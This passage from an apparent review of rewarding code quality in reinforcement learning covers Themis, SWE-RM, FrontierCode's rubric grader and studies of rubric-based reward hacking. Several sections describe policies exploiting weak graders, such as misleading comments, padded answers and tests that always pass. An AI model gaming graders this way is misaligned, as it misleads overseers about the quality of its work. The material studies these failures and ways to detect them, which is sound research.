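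The database query limits the data further by accepting only commits in which the file keeps its name and location, which excludes commits that move a file to the module where it belongs. Training examples also have a maximum length of 4,096 tokens, or roughly a few hundred lines of code. A pair can still show a developer breaking up a long class within one file, but not whether the new classes suit the rest of the system. None of the safeguards addresses this, since one of them is the rule that restricts each pair to a single file.

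### Length as a shortcut

Reward models' scores tend to depend on length. Kadam cites a study of chatbots by Singhal and colleagues, who found that much of the improvement in reward during training came from longer answers, and traced this to the reward models. Kadam adds that nobody has studied this effect directly on code quality.

Training on commits could bias a model toward either longer or shorter programs. Security fixes often add a check, while readability changes often delete dead code or merge repeated lines. Suppose 65% of the readability commits made a file shorter. A model that used only length could then reach 65% accuracy on them by always scoring the shorter program higher, and a score difference of about 0.62 would minimise its loss. Because Themis receives the criterion as input, it could learn to favour longer programs for security and shorter ones for readability.

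Paul and colleagues do not report how well length alone would do on their benchmark, so it isn't clear how much of Themis's accuracy could come from length. If Themis favours short programs, it shares the weakness of Robeyns and Aitchison's analyser score, which can reward leaving out a necessary check. Measuring accuracy on pairs of programs of nearly equal length would be a simple way to find out how serious the problem is.

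### SWE-RM, a scorer for correctness

Themis has not yet served as a reward in a published training run, but a related scorer has. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model to judge the work of coding agents, which read a repository, edit files and run commands over many steps. It reads the whole session, up to 256,000 tokens, and answers whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of a yes relative to a no:

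$$s = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

SWE-RM can score changes across many files, which Themis cannot. But it is trained on single sessions that tests label as resolved or unresolved, not on Bradley-Terry pairs. It therefore learns to predict whether a patch works, not whether it is well designed.

Shum and colleagues then trained an agent with a reward that combines this score with the real tests. The reward is $1 + s$ if the patch passes, $s$ if it fails, and $s - 0.5$ if the agent doesn't finish. Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a failing patch never gets a higher reward than a passing one, which gives some of the protection of a gate. The score also separates patches in groups where all pass or all fail, so those groups still provide a training signal.

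The agent trained this way resolved 54.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on tests alone. Shum and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference, but the agent trained with the combined reward also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other benchmarks.

Their warning about choosing a scorer may be more useful here than the gain. They compared two early scorers that raised the share of resolved issues by similar amounts when used for best-of-n, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the scorers were used as rewards, the first led to steady improvement, but the second made training unstable until it collapsed.

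Best-of-n only needs the top-ranked patch to be good, but training uses the scores of all the patches and the size of the differences between those scores. The second scorer was worse overall at separating good patches from bad ones. It was also poorly calibrated, meaning its scores did not match the real chance of success. For instance, patches scored 0.9 might work only 60% of the time.

Themis's accuracy on pairs measures how well it separates good programs from bad ones, and Paul and colleagues cite earlier work in which such accuracy correlated strongly with results after training. But accuracy depends only on which program scored higher, not by how much, and Paul and colleagues report no calibration figures. Calibration is also harder to define for readability. Shum and colleagues could compare each score with a test result, but a readability score would have to be compared with many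 human judgements of the same program.

### The missing experiment

Paul and colleagues present Themis as a viable source of rewards for training, but they did not train a policy with it. Kadam lists learned scorers among the least-studied approaches for every quality dimension. As of October 2026, he had found no well-documented study that used a learned maintainability scorer as a reinforcement learning reward and then measured maintainability independently. The nearest case is SecCoderX, but its reward model evaluates security.

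Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred program in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the policy drifts from its starting point. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) applies DPO and a related method to five language models, and examines correctness, readability, style and maintainability. With DPO, the policy has no scorer to exploit during training, but it still picks up flaws in the pairs.

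An experiment to close the gap would train the same policy twice, once with tests alone and once with tests plus a readability score that counts only for programs that pass. It would also need a third group, in which the policy trained on tests alone writes several programs and Themis picks one, because best-of-n achieved most of the improvement that training did when analysers provided the score. Developers would then need to work with the code without knowing which method produced it. If only Themis's score improved, the policy might have learned either better design or what a typical commit from before 2019 looks like.

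## Grading by maintainers' rubrics

The commits a model trains on show what developers changed but rarely why they preferred the new version. The maintainers who review a project's changes usually know why. Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write down what they would check before merging a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories.

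In each FrontierCode task, an agent gets a repository, a short description of the change, and the project's guidelines on testing and style. The agent edits the code, and a grader checks the patch against a rubric written for that task. FrontierCode is a benchmark, but its grader could serve as a training reward because it gives every patch a number. The rubrics also cover aspects of design that analysers and commit data leave out.

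### Two patches that print the same warning

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project whose code prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for all of them. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel that programs use for messages about problems. A minimal version would be

```cpp
auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & {
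  std::cerr << "warning: ";
  return std::cerr;
}
```

where `std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error. The function prints the prefix and returns the channel, so that the calling code can add the message.

Some warnings run over several lines. With shortened messages, the rubric requires this form:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Few projects need it.\n";
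```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Few projects need it.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, but the second relies on `LOG_WARNING` always writing to standard error. Suppose a developer later replaces `std::cerr` inside the function to save the project's warnings in a file. The first version then sends the whole message to the file, while the second sends one line there and leaves the other on the screen, where it makes little sense alone. The developer would have to search the code for every such leftover line, which a shared function should make unnecessary.

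A test that compares outputs can't distinguish the two patches. An analyser rule against `std::cerr` would catch the second patch, but it would also flag ordinary error messages that belong on `std::cerr`. A test could expose the difference by changing `LOG_WARNING` before running the program, but the test's author would have to anticipate that change. In a rubric, the maintainer can require that a multi-line warning go through `LOG_WARNING` as a whole.

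The maintainer made this requirement a blocker, a criterion a patch must meet to be merged, so Opus's patch failed as completely as one that doesn't compile. That is harsh for a fault that affects no users today, and another maintainer might have merged the patch and tidied those lines afterwards. Still, the task was meant to put all warnings behind one function, and the patch left parts of them outside it.

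### From criteria to a score

Blockers include correct behaviour but can also cover speed or the size of the change. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style, type safety and readability, which a maintainer would like to see but would not necessarily insist on. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the patch meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight. If the weighted sum is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

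$$S = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{if the patch meets every blocker} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the blockers in one task carry 60% of the weight. A patch that meets all of them, plus other criteria worth half of the remaining weight, scores 0.8, but a patch that misses one blocker scores 0 even if it meets every other criterion. This is a gated reward like the $c(0.5 + 0.5q)$ discussed earlier, except that the gate can include design requirements as well as tests.

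The gate seems to account for most of the differences in score. Soon after the launch, Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 5 met all the blockers in 57.6% of its attempts on the full benchmark and scored 53.8%. If both figures come from the same runs, the passing patches earned 93% of the available weight on average, so non-blockers can't have made much difference between their scores.

The models may still have failed often on quality, because the gap between the two figures doesn't include failures on design blockers like the one for `LOG_WARNING`, which lower the pass rate itself. For the same reason, Kadam's finding that quality criteria lowered models' scores by only 1 to 8 points on FrontierCode may understate the effect.

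In training, design blockers would create more groups in which every patch fails and the policy learns nothing. If all eight patches in a group split the warning as Opus did, none would get credit for clearer names or better tests. If the requirement were a non-blocker, the policy could still learn from other differences between the patches, such as clearer names or better tests. It couldn't learn from that group to keep warnings together, because every patch makes the same mistake.

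### What the grader checks

Lu and colleagues use ordinary tests where they can and a language model for qualities that no program can check reliably.

| Check | What the grader does | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | Adds the maintainer's tests to the repository, runs them and removes them | All the tests pass |
| Commands | Runs a command, for example to build the project or check its style | The command reports no error |
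| Agent's tests on the old code | Runs the tests that the agent wrote on the code as it was before the patch | The tests fail |
| Adapted tests | Has a language model fit the tests to the patch, then runs them | The adapted tests pass |
| Scope | Compares the files and lines changed with the maintainer's limits | The change stays within the limits |
| Reading the diff | Gives a language model the lines added and removed, with a criterion in plain language | The model's score reaches a threshold |

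Maintainers expect a patch to come with tests, but an agent can easily write tests that pass whatever the code does. A useful test for a bug fix has to fail on the code that still contains the bug. The grader therefore needs to run the agent's tests on the old code to catch tests that always pass, and on the new code to catch tests that always fail. The check on the old code is weaker for new features, because any test that calls a new function such as `LOG_WARNING` will fail there even if it checks nothing useful.

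Adapted tests address the opposite problem, correct patches that fail the tests. If a task leaves the agent free to choose names, a test that calls `read_config` will fail on a patch that names the same function `load_config`. Cognition's tool for this, mutagent, uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the application's code, until such details match. The verdict still comes from running the tests, but it depends on the language model changing only details that don't matter. If the model repaired a bug while matching the names, a wrong patch would pass. Lu and colleagues give no separate error rate for the tool.

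The scope check can list files that the agent may edit, must leave alone or must delete. It can also limit the number of lines or files changed, or how much the code grows. A language model checks finer limits, such as keeping a change inside one function.

The language model that reads the diff can judge architectural quality more directly than the other checks, because maintainers can describe the architecture they want. For example, a criterion might require new database queries to go in the storage module. The model then only has to decide whether the patch follows that rule, which is easier than deciding what a good architecture would be. The analysers in earlier experiments had no such description of the intended design. However, someone has to write the rule for each task, and the grader may miss a serious design fault that nobody anticipated.

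### Testing the rubrics

A rubric is harder to check than a test because it has to reject broken patches and also sensibly rank working ones, which can deserve different scores.

Each task's author therefore played a lazy or dishonest programmer, looking for a wrong or incomplete solution that would still pass the rubric. Devin also searched for loopholes. To check whether the criteria were too rigid, the author wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference and tested whether it passed.

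The author wrote four more solutions, aimed at different scores between 0 and 100%, to check whether the rubric distinguished mediocre work from good work. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then reviewed the task, and most tasks went through several revisions. The researchers also solved a random selection of tasks to check that the instructions were clear and the grading was fair.

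Calibration would be especially important for a training reward, which, like Shum and colleagues' scorers, has to rate weak patches sensibly as well as strong ones. Four solutions at different levels test part of that range. But the same person wrote the criteria and the solutions, so the exercise mainly shows that the rubric reflects that person's opinion, not that another maintainer of the same project would rank the four solutions the same way.

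The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the launch, argues that all this work only moves the decision about what good code is from one annotator to a group of maintainers and Cognition researchers. A group is still better than one person, but its judgement needs an independent check, since METR's blind review showed how far maintainers' opinions can differ. Lu and colleagues report no blind review of patches graded with their rubrics.

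FrontierCode's developers claim a large reduction in grading errors, but they describe it in two ways. In one place, they say it has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning that it accepts fewer wrong patches. In another, they say it makes 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks". Misclassifications would also include correct patches that a benchmark rejects. They give only this relative figure, which could mean a drop in the error rate from 20% to 3.8%, or from 5% to just under 1%.

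A large improvement in spotting wrong patches is plausible. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* counts a task as solved if the tests for the new behaviour and the older tests all pass, so its results are only as reliable as those tests. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* describes an audit of three public datasets for training coding agents, in which nearly a third of the tasks accepted a wrong patch.

But the 81% figure is little evidence of how well the quality criteria work, because Lu and colleagues define both kinds of error by whether the solution is correct. Opus's `LOG_WARNING` patch was correct by that definition. Measuring an error rate for the quality criteria would require a different comparison, such as with the decisions of maintainers who had not seen the rubric.

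### Scores at launch and since

When Cognition launched FrontierCode on 8 June 2026, it reported results for all 150 tasks (Extended), the hardest 100 (Main) and the hardest 50 (Diamond). Each model tried every task five times at each reasoning setting, and its result is the average at its best setting. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond, and the best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8%.

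Those figures are no longer comparable with newer ones, because Cognition revised the benchmark. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored 46.5% on the Main tasks of version 1.1, 12 points higher than the same model scored before. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the revised version gives zero to any run that used the internet unfairly, for instance by looking up the solution. That rule can only lower scores, so something else must have caused the rise.

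In October 2026, Cognition released a harder version with 43% more blockers, drawn from 55% more repositories. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning setting.

| Model | Version 1.1, Main (%) | Version 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 54.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 47.6 | 28.6 |
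| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 47.5 | 26.3 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta) | 47.0 | 24.3 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 44.2 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 43.9 | 19.3 |

The best and worst of these models are 10.7 points apart on version 1.1 and 27.8 points apart on version 2.0. A month later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported scores on version 2.0 of 47.3% for Opus 5.5, 46.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 43.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Opus 5.5 had scored almost two points lower in October under the same name, so a lead of a point or two between models means little.

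The scores also don't directly predict how often a maintainer would merge a model's work. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its reviews often found edge cases that the merged code missed, including a security flaw in one project. The standard can therefore be higher than the one the project applied to a human contributor.

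### A grader from a company that sells an agent

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it trains its own coding models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's score of 50.0% on version 1.1 of FrontierCode. Pan and colleagues write that the company's principles of good software engineering now guide both its training and FrontierCode. A company that builds both the benchmark and the model can fit one to the other, even unintentionally.

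The published scores allow a partial check for overfitting to the benchmark. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further. If that training had merely fitted version 1.1, SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 would probably have shrunk on version 2.0, which came out after SWE-2. The lead was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, so the gain carried over.

The results for its successor, SWE-2.1, are more ambiguous. It leads Kimi K3.1, a newer version of the model it started from, by 21.4 points on FrontierCode 2.0. It trails by 9.7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks. But it also leads on two other benchmarks, by 12.5 points on ProgramBench and 16.1 points on SWE Marathon. Cognition may simply have trained SWE-2.1 for the kind of work that FrontierCode measures.

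Outsiders can't settle the question, because the tasks are private. Lu and colleagues have a good reason for withholding them, which is to keep them out of training data, and they offer to evaluate any developer's model. But other researchers can't examine the rubrics or run the graders on their own patches. Epoch AI's figures aren't a separate measurement, because they come from Cognition's leaderboard.

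### Local taste and expert time

Even a rubric written honestly and carefully reflects one project's conventions. The jsonschema task calls for a function declared as `auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream &`, a notation that many C++ projects don't use. A model that learned to prefer this notation everywhere would annoy the maintainers of those projects.

Training on 36 projects with different habits could teach a model to learn and follow each project's conventions, which would be useful in any codebase. But the model could also learn the habits common among well-known open-source projects, which a company with its own conventions might not want. Researchers would need to test the model on projects whose maintainers had no part in the training to find out which it had learned.

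The labor required is the larger obstacle to using such rubrics as a reward. At 40 hours per task, the 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. The table shows how long other training sets would take at the same rate, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Training set | Tasks | Years of expert work |
|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and Aitchison's Python problems | 200 | 4 |
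| Yao and colleagues' largest set, APPS+ | 2,038 | 41 |
| Code-R1's problems with tests | 12,000 | 240 |

A large AI company could afford the first of these, and perhaps the second. It could also reuse the rubrics in every later training run, paying again only for the computing used in grading. But nobody knows how many tasks it would take to teach a model good design in large repositories.

Using experts to check other graders would take less of their time. The calibration step alone should have produced 600 solutions with intended scores, four for each of the 150 tasks. Researchers could test whether an automatic scorer ranks each set of four correctly. Themis's readability scores, for example, still need this kind of independent check. Cognition would have to share the solutions or run the test itself.

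### Would scope limits punish useful refactoring?

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. A reward that penalises large changes could teach a model to avoid refactoring even where a codebase needs it.

Suppose a shop's code calculates discounts in five files, and one of them rounds the price incorrectly. The smallest patch corrects that file. A better one might move the calculation into a shared function, so that later fixes are needed in only one place, but this changes at least five files. If the rubric has a blocker that limits the patch to two files, the shared function scores 0 while the small correction can get full marks. Training with GRPO would then make the model less likely to refactor.

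Maintainers have good reasons for such limits. Large changes take longer to review and are more likely to break something, and a patch that combines a bug fix with a reorganisation is harder to undo. Many maintainers would welcome the shared function but ask for it in a separate pull request.

FrontierCode's limits are also less crude than a general penalty on size. SecCoderX applied the same length limits to every program, whereas a maintainer sets the scope for each task and can allow more files where a good solution needs them. The `LOG_WARNING` task, for example, is a small refactoring that requires edits throughout the code. Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, for instance by requiring an agent to fix the same bug in a related part of the code that the request doesn't mention. In the discount example, this requirement would reject the smallest patch if the other copies had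 the same rounding error.

Limits on patch size are more likely to cause harm when the agent finds a better design than the maintainer expected. They reflect the solutions the task's author had in mind, and checking them against one valid alternative won't reveal every good design they exclude. A maintainer reviewing a real pull request could read an unexpectedly large patch and decide to accept it, whereas an automatic limit on the number of files would fail the patch regardless of its design. Treating size as a non-blocker would reduce the harm, because a larger patch would lose only part of its score.

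Training could also include tasks that ask for refactoring. Scale Labs plans a separate leaderboard in *SWE Atlas* for such tasks, in which agents restructure code to make it more readable and maintainable while preserving its behaviour. Training on such tasks would give the model practice in making large changes well. But the model would learn from the request that the code needs restructuring, so it would still get no practice in recognising this while working on something else.

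## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric

If FrontierCode's grader supplied the training reward, the model would write thousands of patches, and training would reinforce any that the grader overrated. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements of this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but they trained models to answer medical and science questions rather than write code. Applying their results to code is an inference, but they describe two failures that could also occur there. The grader may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important.

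### Two graders and a panel

Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. For example, one criterion required the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A language model marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. This reward is FrontierCode's score without the gate, so no test can catch a wrong answer.

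Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They ran each training twice and changed only the grader, using the cheap GPT-4o-mini for one run and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B for the other.

A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training, so the policy could not learn the panel's weaknesses. The three judges come from different companies, although OpenAI also made both training graders.

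Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the grader newly credits four criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects one of them, the rate is 25%. The measure is meant to be conservative, so a credit that even one judge accepts doesn't count as exploitation.

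| Training run | Grader's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

The starting rates partly reflect ordinary grading errors. The original model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by the panel's count, so mistaken credits made up a large share of all its credits. The rise in these rates is better evidence than their starting level that the policy was learning to exploit the grader.

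Training with the weak grader improved the answers at first. On the medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 halfway through training, then fell to 0.36. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so a developer watching only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450 (a quarter, according to the paper's text). The model trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

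Larger models did not solve the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel gave higher scores, but the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 points.

### How the graders went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected, about seven times as many with the weak grader as with the strong one. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

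- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the grader inferred something that the answer never stated, or overlooked a missing explanation.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic or used a related concept but did not make the required claim.

The proportions barely differed between the two graders. The better grader made the same kinds of mistake less often, which suggests that choosing a better grader reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

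The panel may also be wrong in some of the remaining cases. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, scoring 80.2 for agreement on the medical criteria while they scored between 79.7 and 80.9. So it is hard to tell which is right when the strong grader and the panel disagree. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, since it scored only 76.3.

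### When the rubric itself is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three judges to compare the original model with the one trained with the strong medical grader. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics.

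| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting is a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight rewards answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, and less than 9% rewards them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of inclusion criteria met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell slightly.

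Longer answers also contained more false claims. But meeting more inclusion criteria barely correlated with the proportion of claims that were false, so the answers may have had more errors mainly because they made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Training on a rebalanced rubric would test the explanation directly, but they did not do this.

The comparison without rubrics was not quite neutral either. The judges had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable medical standard, but it favours the original model's style. No people compared the answers as a whole, and each configuration was trained only once.

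With the stronger grader, the drop in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 alone, shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. The original science model's answers still won more often than the trained model's. Even a perfect grader would have rewarded long, complete answers, because most of the criteria required them.

### The same two failures in code

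Suppose a maintainer's rubric says that pricing code must not access the database. A policy submits this:

```python
# Pricing only. Database access is kept in the storage module.
def order_total(order_id):
    lines = db.execute(
        "SELECT price, count FROM lines WHERE order_id = ?", (order_id,)
    )
    return sum(price * count for price, count in lines)
```

The comment describes a separation of concerns that the code lacks. A developer can't use the function to price an unsaved basket, because it always reads from the database. A grader that relies on the comment makes the same kind of error as one that credits a medical answer for mentioning the right topic.

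If the patches in a group differ only in whether they received this credit, GRPO would strongly reinforce the misleading comment, however little weight the criterion has. A more careful grader would help, as would removing comments before grading or having a program check which modules access the database.

Better grading would not help with the second failure. Suppose another criterion asks for the tax calculation to be modular, with an interface that allows other tax rules. The policy writes:

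```python
class TaxPolicy(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def apply(self, subtotal): ...

class StandardTaxPolicy(TaxPolicy):
    def apply(self, subtotal):
        return subtotal * (1 + SALES_TAX)

class TaxPolicyFactory:
    def create(self):
        return StandardTaxPolicy()
```

This code meets the criterion, and the grader is right to credit it. But if the shop has only one tax rate, a one-line function would do the same job, and the next developer has to read three classes to find the multiplication. If 90% of the rubric's weight is for things to include and 10% is for avoiding needless code, the layered version can score 0.90, while a plain function that misses only a modularity criterion worth 15% scores 0.85.

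A maintainer could add a criterion against interfaces with only one implementation, but whether such an interface is the right choice depends on the project's plans, as with the split payment function.

Rubrics for code may be less lopsided than RubricHub's. FrontierCode limits the size of a change, which penalises some padding, and its tests catch functional errors that the medical rubrics could miss. These safeguards should reduce both failures, but they would not reject the false comment, and they would also accept the three tax classes if the size limits were generous.

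Some evidence suggests that rubrics can detect padding in code. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent explores the repository and writes a rubric for each issue, and a grader then scores patches without running them. The rubrics flagged problems such as unnecessary edits even in patches that passed the tests. Scale Labs reports that choosing the best of 16 patches this way resolved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, at least 3.5 points more than other ways of choosing. The rubric score would rank a patch that passed the tests above one that failed about 89% of the time.

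These results come from selecting patches, though. Shum and colleagues found that two scorers that were about equally useful for selection could behave very differently as rewards. A rubric that ranks a fixed set of patches well may therefore still fail once a policy adapts to it.

### Catching the problem in training

A developer can regularly have a second, stronger judge grade the policy's work, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check, run every 20 training steps on tasks unlike those in training. This check tracks the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects.

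Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collect ten answers per question, and then calculate the probability that the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. This probability should rise as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training.

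However, the measure is based on the rubric as the goal, so it can't be used to detect what the rubric omits. With the strong medical grader, the measure kept improving until the end of training, even though the judges without rubrics preferred the original model.

In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions by the panel's count when it had the rubric in its prompt. That was about twice what any training run with the weak grader reached without the rubric in the prompt, partly because the rubrics contain much of the answer. A project's coding conventions don't depend on the task in this way, so a team could put them in the prompt and test whether that is enough before paying for training.

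Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They built biases into a judge and trained policies against it. Because they knew what the judge overrated, they could see when a policy began to exploit it. They also tested an agent that looks for this moment in the training logs. A similar experiment for code could use a judge that overrates confident comments.

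Other researchers try to prevent the exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. This makes it harder for the policy to tailor answers to particular criteria, but it can't supply criteria that the full rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training, which comes closer to addressing those omissions.

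### What developers report

Several companies say they already reward code quality in training. Their accounts describe methods in more detail than results, and none includes a comparison that isolates the effect of the quality reward.

Cosine, which sells a coding agent, gives the fullest description of what it penalises. In Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026), "slop" means code that works but gradually makes a codebase worse. The company trained its model Lumen Outpost with four kinds of quality signal:

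- Structural complexity, such as deep nesting or over-engineering.
- Duplication, when a patch adds logic that the codebase already provides.
- Dead code, such as unused variables and imports.
- Departure from the conventions of the surrounding code.

Most of these signals reduce a patch's reward even if the patch completes the task. Cosine also rewards small patches, reuse of existing code and a good fit with the surrounding architecture. In each round, the model proposes edits, a grader checks their correctness and quality, and the final reward combines both.

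The grader works inside a reconstructed copy of the codebase, which matters most for detecting duplication. A new function that formats prices may look good in isolation, but a grader given only the patch can't detect that the project already has one. The analyser rewards for single-function programs had the same limitation.

Cosine's emphasis on penalties also addresses the imbalance in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, which usually rewarded adding material. A penalty for over-engineering could have lowered the score of the three tax classes. However, penalties risk teaching the model to change too little. Cosine's reward for small patches adds to that risk and could discourage the refactoring discussed earlier.

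Cosine reports that Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher on Slop-Bench than Kimi K2.6, the model it started from. It calls this an improvement of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. The company doesn't give the reward's weights or a margin of error, and names no outside party that checked the result. It also doesn't compare Lumen Outpost with a version trained on correctness alone, so other parts of the training could explain some or all of the gain.

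Cognition was using quality rubrics in training before it launched FrontierCode. In *Introducing SWE-1.5* (October 2025), Teo, Jha and colleagues wrote that rewarding models only for passing tests leads to wordy code with too many error handlers. Their training tasks combined ordinary tests, rubrics for code quality and approach, and an agent that tried out the finished product in a browser. Experts then looked for ways to trick the graders, which the team calls reward hardening. The team reports that in early results, several rounds of this greatly reduced the number of wrong solutions the graders accepted, but it gives no figures.

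Teo and colleagues described the training as small-scale and expected larger effects on code quality in later models. Cognition used about 100 times as much computing power to train the next model, SWE-1.6. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that this model no longer wrote unnecessary tests and documentation, but had begun to overthink and to check its own work excessively. They attribute the new behaviors to large-scale reinforcement learning and don't say whether the rubrics contributed to either change.

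Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that reflects correctness, brevity and sound engineering principles, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. Even with these rewards, the model started to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments during training. Cursor watches for such habits and adds further rewards when they appear, though this only works for habits that somebody notices. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a similar approach as a next step, in which rubrics are updated during training.

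Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because dividing inflates small differences between equally correct attempts. Without the division, training would push the model less strongly towards the misleading comment above if the criterion rewarding that comment had a small weight.

Some rubrics grade how an agent works instead of the code it produces. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that uses such rubrics. At each stage of a task, the agent proposes several ways to continue, and a judge picks one using four equally weighted rubrics, which cover following the recommended workflow, gathering useful information, planning, and avoiding errors. The model then learns only from sessions whose final patch passed the tests.

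The resulting model solved more SWE-bench Verified issues than one trained on sessions chosen by tests alone. The judge could also see the correct patch, which would help it identify steps toward the fix. But none of the four rubrics covers whether the final code is well designed, so the gain is evidence of better problem-solving, not better architecture.

### Rewarding how a page looks

*Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) fully describes an example of training with graded quality, though the quality is visual. The models write web pages, and three agents supply the reward. One checks the page's basic syntax. If the page passes, GPT-5 rates a screenshot on its match to the request, its visual elements and its layout, and an agent based on GPT-4o clicks through the page to see whether it responds properly. The reward is a weighted sum of the three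 results.

Xiao and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They first trained the models on 358,000 examples of charts and web pages, then used GRPO with the three agents. Their 4-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on OpenDesign, their own benchmark of 840 web page tasks.

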